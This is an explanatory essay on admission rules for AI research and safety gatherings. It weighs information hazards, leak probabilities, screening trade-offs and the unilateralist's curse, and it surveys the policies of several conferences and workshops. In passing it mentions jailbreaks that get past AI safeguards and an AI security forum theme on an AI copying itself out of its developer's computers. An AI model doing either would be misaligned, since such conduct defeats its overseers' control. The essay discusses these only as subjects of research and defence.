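# Who may attend AI research and safety gatherings: the role of dual-use and information-hazard norms

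## What a gathering can restrict, and why information is one of the reasons

AI research and safety gatherings are conferences, workshops and private meetings where people who build artificial intelligence, study its risks or write policy about it meet in person. AI safety is the part of the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or behaviour their makers never intended. Before a gathering opens, its organisers have to decide whom to let in and what attendees may take away.

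Organisers decide who may attend in very different ways. A large academic conference may admit anyone who registers and pays. Other conferences require an application and turn some applicants down, and small workshops are often by invitation. A closed meeting on a sensitive subject may add vetting, which means checking an applicant's identity, background or references. A government-hosted meeting may admit only certain delegations or nationalities, and a classified session admits only people with a security clearance. An event's admission rule is its stated condition for getting in.

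A gathering may have a strict admission rule for several unrelated reasons. One is the concern that an attendee might learn information there and use it to do harm. The usual terms for discussing this concern come from biosecurity and philosophy, and two of the main ones are less precise than they seem.

### Dual-use research and information hazards

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives "dual-use science" nearly the same meaning, with healthcare and energy as examples of good uses and biological and chemical weapons as examples of bad ones. AI research can also be dual-use. Red teams search AI systems for weaknesses, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a system's safeguards. A talk that explains a new jailbreak helps developers block it, but also helps anyone in the audience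 who wants to use it before then.

People do not agree on what "dual-use" means, though. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system for dangerous AI capabilities, noted that the term had no standard definition for AI and that other fields use it in two conflicting senses. In US federal regulations it describes items with both commercial and military applications, while elsewhere it describes anything that people can use for good or ill. A component may be dual-use in the first sense without anyone thinking it especially dangerous.

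*Thorny Roses* (2023) defined dual use more narrowly, as the malicious reuse of research artefacts developed without harmful intent. The paper drew on a survey of researchers in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language). Its definition excludes unintended side effects and work whose main purpose is harmful, which in the paper's view includes software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Whether a case counts as dual use therefore depends on the intent of the person reusing the work, which an organiser cannot determine from a registration form.

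Biology has the most developed official rules, and their wording has just changed. *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined dual-use research much as above and singled out a smaller class "of concern", which covered life-sciences work that experts could reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that someone could turn into a significant threat with little or no modification. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced it in July 2026. The new policy no longer defines "dual use research". Its central category is "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in certain listed ways, and it includes an "information hazard" among the effects that can count as a significant negative consequence for society.

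The 2026 policy gives organisers of AI meetings little guidance. It places duties on researchers, their institutions and federal funders. Its provisions on communication mostly concern manuscripts and journals, and it does not mention conferences. The prohibition does not cover purely computational work unless that work involves a country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern.

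The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, although that can also do harm. Bostrom classified the hazards by how the information travels and by what kind of harm results. Three of his types apply directly to meetings.

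A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to replicate it. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to a potent possibility that is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary must search through countless ways of doing harm to find a good one, so experts who discuss which weaknesses worry them most have done part of the search for him. A workshop on the worst vulnerabilities of current AI systems comes close to a pure attention hazard, even if every paper on its reading list is online.

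Data, idea and attention hazards call for different handling. A speaker can delete data from a slide, but an idea may be short enough for a listener to remember without notes. An attention hazard may begin as soon as the organiser publishes the programme. Restriction can make it worse, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the information is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Publicly announcing a closed meeting carries some of the same risk.

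Bostrom's definition is so broad that it is easy to claim that information hazards govern admission. His catalogue includes film spoilers and the danger that a competitor will obtain a firm's intellectual property. A company that keeps its rivals out of a workshop to protect trade secrets is responding to an information hazard in his sense, and almost any preference for privacy would also qualify. Evidence is needed for the narrower claim that organisers turn people away because those people might learn something that would enable serious harm to the public. Bostrom does not supply that evidence and did not set out to. He left open how common or serious the hazards are, and he thought that in many cases "the best response is no response".

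### What people get from being in the room

Dangerous information is a reason to control attendance only if attending gives people something that reading does not. That could be unpublished results, know-how, contacts or candid talk. If everything said at a conference appears in print the same week, keeping a person out delays their access by only a few days.

Unpublished results may be a weaker reason to restrict attendance than they seem. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, an article on how biologists establish who found something first, criticises meetings for increasingly featuring published or nearly published work. It also says that a talk or poster usually contains too little data and method to establish a discovery, and generally leaves no permanent record. AI may differ from biology, but where the same holds, a data hazard is more likely to be in the paper than in the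 talk. The article credits meetings with providing feedback that improves the work and with training students and junior researchers. Those benefits have little to do with secrets, but anyone the organiser turns away loses them.

Some know-how is tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) defined tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulae, diagrams or written instructions. In Physics Today's *Q&A Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, he described following scientists who were trying to build a new type of carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser, to study how information moved between them. He found that only those who had spent time in a laboratory with a working TEA laser could get one to work.

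MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the historical record and the recollections of bomb designers to argue that tacit knowledge is also crucial to nuclear weapons development. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, they argued, the weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, because anyone who started again would have to reinvent part of the craft rather than copy it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses their distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to examine where states with nuclear ambitions find their workforce.

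If that is right, someone might be unable to do much harm with a published paper alone but get real help from an hour with its author. This is the best reason the theory of knowledge offers for caring who attends, but it is easy to overstate. The laser builders spent time in a working laboratory, and a conference talk is much closer to a paper than to an apprenticeship. People are more likely to gain tacit knowledge through the contacts they make at a meeting, when a chat over coffee leads to a visit, a collaboration or a job. It is also unclear how much of AI research is tacit in Collins's sense. Researchers can copy code exactly, which they can't do with a laser, but running a large training project probably takes a lot of skill that nobody writes down.

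Candid talk is harder to measure, but organisers plainly value it. In a small room, people will say that a method failed, that they doubt a colleague's result or that their employer is cutting corners. Little of this reaches print. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide to using the rule at events held by the research institute Resources for the Future, says the rule is used because it helps groups learn more candid information.

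### Entry, content and repetition

Organisers have three controls, which people often conflate when they discuss "closed" meetings. An admission rule sets who may attend. The organiser or the speaker can also limit what is presented. For example, a speaker might describe a vulnerability but leave out the working code. An information-sharing rule sets what attendees may record, repeat or attribute.

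The best-known information-sharing rule is the Chatham House Rule, which is named after a London think tank and, according to RFF, dates from 1927. Under Chatham House's wording, participants may use the information they receive, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. They may therefore repeat what was said, although people sometimes mistake the rule for a promise of secrecy.

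So the Chatham House Rule suits an official who would like to admit privately that a policy is failing. It does not protect against a data hazard, because an attendee who hears a dangerous method can use it without breaking the rule, as long as they do not say who taught them. When the rule is not strict enough, Chatham House allows an event to be held "off the record" instead.

One control can partly substitute for another. If speakers leave out the sensitive material, attendance can stay open. But screening every attendee does not protect what is said on stage if the organiser then posts recordings of every session. Controls can also vary within one event. Under the AI Security Forum's *Information Sharing Policy*, last edited in August 2024, some sessions are recorded and posted online, while others run under the Chatham House Rule.

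Rules about repeating what was said at a gathering are hard to enforce. *Live Coverage of Scientific Conferences Using Web Technologies* explains that information is what economists call a nonrival good: a person who passes it on still has it, and passing it on keeps getting easier. An organiser cannot take back what a listener has heard, and can do little to one who breaks the rule beyond refusing them a place next time. In practice, these rules depend on admitting only people who can be trusted to keep them. Admission matters even more for tacit knowledge and corridor conversation. An organiser can review slides beforehand but not a conversation in a corridor, so the main way to control who hears it is to control who is in the building.

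### Other reasons for turning people away

None of this establishes that organisers restrict entry because of dangerous information. They have many other reasons to do so, and most of these would also apply to a meeting on a harmless subject.

One reason to restrict attendance is limited space. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* describes a time when the entire field of molecular biology could gather at one Cold Spring Harbor meeting, which is no longer possible. Once a field outgrows its venue, the organiser has to leave some people out, even if none of them poses a risk.

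Organisers may turn people away even when there is room, to keep the conversation useful. Beginners can slow down a specialist workshop, and a networking event works badly if nearly everyone wants to meet the same dozen people. Organisers may also exclude people for reasons of conduct or physical safety, such as having harassed attendees the year before or threatened a speaker, regardless of what those people know or might learn.

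Candour looks more like an information hazard, and under Bostrom's broad definition it often is one. For example, an employee of an AI company may be willing to talk about its shortcomings only if no journalist is present, because she is worried about her job. The harm would fall on her, and the public might well be better off if her remarks got out. The AI Security Forum's organisers write that they expect no journalists and that nobody may quote attendees in public reporting. This protects speakers like her whether or not anyone discusses anything dangerous.

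Organisers have the least choice when the law requires a restriction. Sanctions law may forbid dealings with particular people, and export-control law may forbid releasing particular technology to them. Complying with these laws does not imply that the organiser considers the people affected a threat.

A rejected applicant may get the same polite email whatever the reason, but different reasons lead organisers to run events differently. If capacity is the constraint, a bigger hall lets more people in. Organisers concerned about the quality of discussion select people by expertise or by what they would contribute. Conduct bans apply to individuals for things they did, while legal restrictions tend to depend on lists and nationalities. An organiser who feared that an attendee would learn something dangerous would presumably check identities and backgrounds, ask speakers to withhold detail,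 and forbid attendees to repeat what was said, not only who said it. An event that screens applicants and then puts all its talks online is probably not restricting attendance to protect dangerous information, unless the organiser is worried about informal conversations between sessions.

The reason an organiser gives for restricting a gathering may also make the organiser seem more important. Bostrom warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quoted Arthur Kantrowitz on cultures of secrecy in which access to deeper secrets brings higher status. An invitation to a closed meeting can also bring status, which gives hosts and guests some reason to describe what happens there as more sensitive than it is.

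## The theoretical case for and against restricting attendance

An organiser may have good reason to fear that someone in the audience will misuse what they hear. Whether that justifies turning a particular applicant away depends on the marginal risk, which is the harm added by admitting them, compared with what they could learn or do anyway. A simple way to write it is as a product:

marginal risk = p × s × H

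The marginal risk of admitting a person is p × s × H. Here p is the chance that they leak or misuse the content, s is the share of it that they could not get elsewhere, and H is the harm that all of it would enable, so s × H is the harm from the new share. The organiser has to weigh this risk against V, the defensive and scientific value that the person adds by attending. On this model, anyone whose V exceeds their marginal risk should get in.

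If, to use invented figures, p is 0.1%, s is 10% and H is $100 million, the marginal risk is $10,000, and an attendee whose contribution is worth more than that is worth admitting. Nobody can estimate these numbers with much confidence, but the product is still useful because when one factor is near zero, the other two hardly matter. For example, a known thief adds no risk by attending a talk whose recording and code are already online, even if the subject is dangerous.

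### What counts as new, and to whom

Counting slides is a poor way to estimate s. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares many biological risks to a puzzle that needs several pieces. The hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous, because it saves a bad actor the most work, and it may be a broadly useful technique or tacit knowledge rather than an experimental result. An hour-long talk could review published work until its last minute and then supply the missing step. The same reasoning can also lower the estimated risk, since a piece is less dangerous while many others remain unknown.

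Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Much of their framework also applies to meetings. They call the idea behind s "counterfactual possession", meaning whether the attacker would have acquired the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or by getting it from other attackers.

They reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. An organiser who admits a doubtful applicant because a rival workshop would take him anyway is making the same excuse. But this argument works only if organisers can coordinate, because one strict workshop among twenty lax ones loses an attendee and protects very little.

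How much a person gains also depends on their ability. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Code is most useful to people with less skill, while a scientific insight can help capable people who would not quite have reached it. Talks mostly convey insights, so a competent engineer with bad intentions is probably a greater concern than a complete novice or someone who could have given the talk.

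### Headcount and screening

Suppose each of n attendees independently has the same chance p of leaking. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses an invented p of 0.1%, then halves it to represent vetting that works fairly well.

| Attendees | At least one leak, p = 0.1% | At least one leak, p = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 1% |
| 150 | 14% | 7% |
| 1,500 | 78% | 53% |

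Vetting 1,500 people this well gives the organiser the same protection as inviting 750 people and vetting none of them. To make the large event as safe as an unvetted meeting of 150, vetting would have to cut p by a factor of ten. Few organisers could claim that a form and a reference check achieve this, but any organiser can invite fewer people. If these figures are roughly right, a speaker at a conference of 1,500 should assume that anything said there will get out, whatever the admission rule.

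The chance of at least one leak is the right measure when the first leak does all the damage, as when somebody posts a method online. If each leaker does separate harm, the expected number of leaks matters more. With 1,500 attendees, the expected number is 1.5 without vetting and 0.75 with it.

Independence is a strong assumption. Attendees from the same company may share the same careless habits or compromised laptops, so their leaks would cluster. For the same average p, clustering lowers the chance of at least one leak. At the extreme, if there is a 0.1% chance that everybody leaks and otherwise nobody does, the chance of a leak is 0.1% regardless of the meeting's size.

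On the other hand, the table may understate the difference between small and large events, because p probably rises with headcount. People in a room of 20 know that the others could work out who talked, a deterrent that is gone in a crowd of 1,500.

Screening is worth much more if much of the risk comes from a few people whom the organiser can identify, which the averages do not show. Suppose 15 of the 1,500 attendees each have a 5% chance of leaking and the rest each have a 0.05% chance. The average is still about 0.1%, but excluding those 15 people reduces the total risk about as much as excluding a random half of the audience. To find out whether risk is concentrated in this way, organisers would need a record of past leaks from meetings of different sizes and of who was responsible.

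### One well-meaning person is enough

Nobody in that calculation has to be hostile. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) opens with a hypothetical group of HIV vaccine researchers who have accidentally created an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

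In the model of the unilateralist's curse, every member of a group wants to do good and can act without the others' consent. Each one estimates the value of acting, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harmful action for a good one. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about half. The most optimistic member decides the outcome, even if the group's average judgement is excellent.

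The formula in the table still applies, but p now measures honest disagreement, which background checks won't reduce because it doesn't come from a problem in anyone's background. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They could hold a vote, defer to an existing institution, act only if they think a majority would agree, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should act on any positive estimate, while each member of a group of four should wait for an estimate above 1.

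The curse is thus a weaker argument for turning people away than it first appears. It supports agreeing at the start of a meeting on what information may be shared outside it and who may release it, which has far smaller drawbacks than excluding half the applicants. Smaller groups also help, but mainly when members won't accept a common rule.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also arises where any one person can block something good. If every member of an admissions committee has a veto, the most suspicious member decides, and the committee will refuse too many people even if its members are sensible on average.

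Bostrom and colleagues concede that if one "backtests" their principle, it is not at all clear that following it would have done good, because dissidents acting alone started much of what people now regard as progress. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, bases its argument on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that unilateral action may have offset an excess of deference that has since weakened, at least in science. Both explanations are plausible, but they give no data for either. A fair count of cases in which one researcher went against colleagues over dangerous work, including the forgotten cases, would do more to settle the matter than further modelling.

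### Screening for rare attackers

Another problem with screening is that when hostile applicants are rare, most of the people it rejects may be harmless. Suppose that 1 applicant in 1,000 is hostile, and that a screen catches 80% of hostile applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. These numbers are also invented, and they are favorable to screening. Out of 100,000 applicants, 100 are hostile and the screen stops 80 of them. It also rejects 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless applicants, or about 62 for each hostile applicant it stops.

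The screen lowers the hostile share from 1 in 1,000 applicants to roughly 1 in 4,700 of those admitted. For an event with 1,500 applicants, it would stop 1.2 hostile people on average, let 0.3 through, and wrongly refuse 75 harmless people. That is about 62 wrongful refusals for each hostile person stopped, so the screen is worthwhile if one hostile attendee would do more harm than 62 harmless people would do good. This could easily be true of a session on weaponising a pathogen, but it is hard to believe of a general conference on AI safety, where some of the 62 would have gone on to work on defences.

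Wrongly refusing someone does less harm if the venue would fill anyway, because somebody else takes the seat. The loss is then only the difference in value between the refused person's attendance and their replacement's.

The ratio depends heavily on the base rate of hostile applicants. If 1 applicant in 100 is hostile, the same screen rejects about 6 innocent people for each hostile one, and at 1 in 10,000 it rejects about 625. A small meeting on a topic that intelligence services follow closely may have a far higher base rate than a student conference. Its hostile applicants may also be the hardest to catch, since a competent service can send someone with a real doctorate and good references.

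Organisers could estimate how many rejected applicants were harmless by thoroughly investigating a random sample of them. The catch rate is harder to estimate, because organisers don't usually find out about the hostile people they admitted. Whatever the exact numbers, a rejection from a screen like this is very weak evidence against anyone. In the example, more than 98% of rejected applicants are harmless.

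### Whether keeping someone out keeps the knowledge from them

The case for restricting attendance assumes that attendees could learn something worth protecting. Tacit knowledge is one candidate. Lewis and colleagues note that biologists seldom communicate practical know-how in their papers, and that this gap may be an important barrier to misuse.

The case of Collins's laser builders suggests, though, that two days of talks may be too short to pass on much know-how of this kind. Researchers can test this when an outside event keeps some people away from a meeting, by checking whether those who attended can afterwards do things that equally skilled readers of the papers cannot.

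Unpublished methods and results are a simpler case, because a speaker can reveal them in one sentence. According to Lewis and colleagues, the dispute over making H5N1 bird flu more contagious began in September 2011, when the virologist Ron Fouchier presented his work at a conference in Malta. A US advisory board later recommended against publishing that work and a similar study, but the conference audience had already heard about Fouchier's work.

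*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what the two countries' AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate AI models, should tell their foreign counterparts. Sharing preliminary research could build trust and save others from duplicating work, but it could also leak research that makes AI more capable.

One argument against restricting attendance is that most content comes out eventually, so restriction only delays access. Delay can be valuable, but its value depends on who is delayed. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for AI systems whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) a developer either releases or withholds. In the model, when weights are withheld, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders both look for substitutes through theft, intermediaries or rival products. If adversaries find substitutes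 faster, withholding gives them an advantage over defenders.

In Commey's baseline, adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43 years. After one year, roughly 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have one. Immediate release would therefore have given new access to the other 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders. These rates are model assumptions, not measurements of real groups.

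The result also does not show that openness is better. Opportunists who would never have found a substitute gain almost the full capability from a release, and nobody can recall the weights. Commey found that each of the four policies in the model, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, was best under some assumptions.

A meeting differs from a set of weights, but restricting either can be judged by comparing how long it delays different outsiders. An intelligence service refused a place at a workshop can send someone else, befriend an attendee or break into the speaker's computer. A doctoral student in a country with few AI researchers may have to wait for the paper. If these are the typical outsiders, a strict admission rule mostly delays the student, but the rule works as intended if the typical threat is an opportunist with no contacts. Lewis and colleagues similarly conclude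 that, in biology, easily discovered information is safer to share when the likely bad actors are few and sophisticated than when they are many and unskilled.

Even fully public content can do harm if a meeting draws attention to it, as Bostrom argued. Lewis and colleagues give the historical example of al-Qaeda, which was prompted to start a bioweapons programme by American concern about bioterrorism. Organisers can do little about this risk by restricting attendance, and keeping the meeting's agenda private would help more than checking passports.

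### Whether defenders can use it

V may be large when the people turned away are defenders. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who in 2013 reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The researchers withheld the genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, but this also severely limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. Secrecy also slowed the discovery that the threat was smaller than it had seemed. When other laboratories eventually obtained the bacterium, their findings contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

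Computer security has a long tradition of favoring openness to outsiders. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies this tradition to AI, arguing from security researchers' experience that giving outsiders access can make products more robust. It adds that the research community will not go away if it is neglected.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that what software security has learned about disclosure applies to other fields. Disclosure works well for software because a developer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Some flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive the master key to a building from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. Disclosure helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better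 bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that much AI misuse is harder to fix than a software flaw, and closer to a flaw in physical locks, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Detection is of limited help, since an attacker can train a system to evade the detector. They tentatively concluded that publication would be a net loss for security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

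That conclusion covers only security. They deliberately left out the other benefits of openness, which could outweigh the loss, and they were writing while researchers were still arguing over GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator. Their test also gives different results for different talks. A method for finding software bugs may well favour defenders if developers can patch the bugs it finds, but a method for imitating a relative's voice probably doesn't.

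More recent work does not settle whether research helps attackers or defenders more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI research meant for defence may also speed up attacks, and cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified 1,162 citations in 16 survey papers on AI security and found 1.24 papers on attacks for every one on defences. This suggests that an AI security workshop will include plenty of attack material, but the count doesn't measure which side uses the papers more. For a given session, it is more useful to know whether a defence exists, who would have to adopt it, and whether those people will attend.

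A closed meeting can give defenders a head start if, as Commey sets out, the chosen recipients put a protection in place before adversaries find a substitute for the withheld information and before the public release. Suppose defenders need six months on average, which is an invented figure, adversaries need Commey's average of 1.05 years, and the speaker publishes three months after the workshop. If both waiting times are exponentially distributed, as in Commey's model, the chance of a useful head start is about 35%. Publishing after a year raises it to 64%, and never publishing raises it to 68%. So a closed session followed quickly by a paper may achieve little, and permanent secrecy adds little over a year's delay. Commey's model leaves out leaks by the recipients, which would lower all three figures.

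### Closed groups and their insiders

The botulinum case also illustrates the worry that closed groups go unchecked, since outsiders found the apparent error once they had access to the material. Participants in a closed AI safety meeting could likewise convince themselves that a weak result is sound, or that a harmless one is dangerous, with no one present who has a reason to object.

Admitting more people improves scrutiny only if some of them test the claims, and they may not. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone. Still, outsiders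 could read these papers, and apparently few had checked them.

The worry is more serious when a group wants to avoid scrutiny. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) uses the leak formula to model conspiracies among staff in Britain's National Health Service. Each member beyond the minimum needed raises the risk of discovery without improving the chance of success, so the conspirators keep their group small. An AI company hiding a safety failure has the same reason to hold a small meeting as researchers protecting the public from a dangerous method. But a leak from the company might do good, which would make H negative and reverse the calculation.

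In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledged that their principle could strengthen groups that are already powerful. They gave the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would prefer to be bad at cooperating. They also discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, but much of the American public, which had no access, might have voted for it.

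Ellsberg is also relevant to admission because he had been vetted for a high-level security clearance. He leaked anyway because he disagreed with the secrecy. His case shows that vetted people can leak, but it does not show that vetting is useless, since unvetted people might leak more often. Testing this would require the leak rate in both groups, and the comparison is complicated because cleared insiders usually have access to more valuable secrets.

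Restricting attendance also doesn't stop outsiders from working out dangerous information for themselves. In the late 1970s, when perhaps only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb works, the staff of the *Progressive* magazine pieced it together and published it.

### Restricting part of a meeting

Several recent proposals divide content by sensitivity, which avoids a choice between an open event and a closed one. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights from risk models widely but restricting detailed scenarios and parameters to trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the level of detail each audience receives to depend on its clearance or legal mandate. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) similarly recommends that research organisations share as much as they can but give sufficiently sensitive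 details only to vetted experts and authorities.

For a conference, this would mean open talks plus a small screened session for the few details with a high s. Leaks would be less likely because, if the session has 20 people, organisers can screen them thoroughly and only those 20 hear the sensitive part. The base-rate problem also matters less, since a harmless person wrongly kept out of the session can still attend the rest of the conference. But the arrangement depends on speakers knowing in advance which details are dangerous, and Lewis and colleagues doubt that biologists can clearly separate hazardous information from the rest.

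*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that trusted institutions use AI systems that do sensitive research only through monitored online services, with identity checks, detailed audits and instant revocation for anyone who shows dangerous intent. It also acknowledges that restricting access concentrates power and that broad access may speed up countermeasures. Meeting organisers can also check identities, but they cannot revoke access to what an attendee has already heard.

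## What the gatherings' own rules say

Most AI gatherings publish some rule about who may attend, and many give a reason. Organisers who worry about what attendees might learn would probably say so in these rules, or at least check attendees' identities.

### Conferences that sell places

The largest machine-learning conferences sell places to almost anyone, limited mainly by the size of the venue. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is splitting its 2026 meeting between Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. NeurIPS (2026) announced that each accepted paper in the core tracks guarantees a place for exactly one author. Co-authors have to register with the general public, first come, first served. People who miss out can join a waiting list for one site. NeurIPS picks from the list at random, giving some weight to how early people joined.

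NeurIPS says it wants to give people around the world fair access and to manage the logistics of three venues. Its later behaviour fits that explanation. After serving authors and the waiting lists for Sydney and Atlanta, NeurIPS put the remaining places back on public sale. An organiser using capacity as an excuse to keep strangers out would not do that. Two years earlier, NeurIPS (2024) had switched to a lottery partway through registration because demand was higher than expected and it wanted to give authors priority. A lottery is a poor way to keep dangerous people out because it selects people at random.

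The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) capped in-person registration for its Seoul conference slightly below the venue's legal maximum, citing logistics, unreliable WiFi and the quality of scientific exchange (ICML, 2026). According to ICML's fact sheet, general registration sold out for the first time, and in-person attendance was 20,456 when the conference opened, compared with a little over 8,000 in total the year before.

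The cap did not apply to virtual registration, which another 2,333 people used. ICML also has a page for a registration lottery, though the pool has no tickets in it. Entrants can buy a virtual pass without affecting their chances. A conference that sells online access to people it has no room for is evidently not trying to keep its content from them.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) sells registrations without selecting attendees. Students must upload a student ID and show it again on arrival, but only to confirm that they qualify for the student discount. The badge rules also seem commercial. ICLR charges $100 for a first replacement badge, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) forbids attendees to let anyone else use theirs.

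When places are scarce, these conferences give priority to people who contribute papers or money, regardless of how much the organisers trust them. ACL (2026), the main conference on computational linguistics, reserved its first registration phase for one presenting author per paper and for employees of its sponsors. ICML also reserved places for sponsors.

### Events that choose their attendees

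Small AI safety events usually select attendees individually. The AI Safety Unconference in Melbourne (AISUM25) had space for about 50. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says the organisers review applications, instead of taking the first 50 people, to get the right mix of perspectives and backgrounds. They expected very little introductory material, and pointed beginners to other resources and future events. They also asked applicants not to treat a rejection as a comment on any individual.

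At an unconference, attendees propose sessions and vote on them, and the organisers build the programme from the results. The Melbourne organisers therefore chose attendees before anyone knew what the sessions would cover, so they could hardly have matched admissions to the sensitivity of the content.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, runs invite-only Alignment Workshops, seminars and specialised events. Anyone can fill in the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*, which asks for their job, research interests and goals for the event, and preferably a link to their publications on Google Scholar. FAR.AI may contact applicants whose background and interests fit, but it warns them not to expect a reply.

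Those answers help FAR.AI judge whether someone would add to a discussion of alignment, but they are much less useful for spotting a hostile applicant, because the form requires no identity document or referee and anyone can link to a stranger's publications. FAR.AI may check applicants further without announcing it.

Under the published rules of the *London Alignment Workshop* in March 2026, everything was off the record by default, including messages on the event's online platforms. A conversation could be reported only if a participant explicitly agreed, and speakers in the main room could choose to go on the record. Anyone who broke the policy risked removal or restrictions on future participation.

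Yet FAR.AI let journalists move freely around the venue as long as they wore press badges. Admitting reporters would have been an odd choice if the organisers had mainly feared that a dangerous method would leak. The policy makes more sense as protection for people who want to speak candidly without their remarks appearing in the news.

FAR.AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative announced the *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* of September 2026 as a closed-door event under the Chatham House Rule, but their objectives included drawing more mainstream academics into AI safety and building a "talent pipeline". They called the workshop invite-only but took applications. In practice, "invite-only" often means that anyone may apply and the organisers decide who attends.

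The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) used the same approach for its first conference, in Paris in February 2025. It was free, but according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, people could attend only by invitation, after submitting a statement of interest or a proposal for a talk or poster. The entry gives no reason for this and lists the media among the expected participants. The 2026 conference seems to have had the same rule. In Manifund's *Help a bootstrapped AI risk literacy founder get to Paris IASEAI 2026*, an invitee seeking money for the trip called the conference invitation-only and said a talk proposal had led to the invitation.

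For the 2026 conference, the organisers of AIMII, a one-day workshop on AI, manipulation and information integrity, told authors that anyone with an accepted submission could register for the workshop day. To attend the rest of the conference, authors had to send IASEAI a separate statement of interest.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, charges for its workshops and selects who attends. Its *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* was open to researchers, builders and funders with demonstrated expertise or a strong interest in the subject. Strong interest is a weak criterion for preventing misuse, since an attacker would presumably have it too. Discussions ran under the Chatham House Rule, but the institute planned to record some presentations.

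### Events about attacking and defending AI

Outside government, information hazards should matter most to admission at events on AI security. The planned themes of the 2024 AI Security Forum, held in Las Vegas the day before the large hacker conference DEF CON, included attacks on AI systems and ways to stop an AI from copying itself out of its developer's computers. AI Security Forum (2024) expected about 180 people and told applicants that applying early improved their chances because space was limited, though applying early doesn't show that someone is trustworthy.

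*Consider attending the AI Security Forum '24, a 1-day pre-DEFCON event* (Rogers-Smith, 2024) lists the forum's aims as creating shared knowledge about the state of AI security, drawing talent into neglected work and starting collaborations. Roughly 30–40% of the previous year's attendees had come from AI companies and research organisations, 20–25% from universities and 15–20% from government agencies and think tanks. The organisers planned a similar mix and asked readers to recommend other people.

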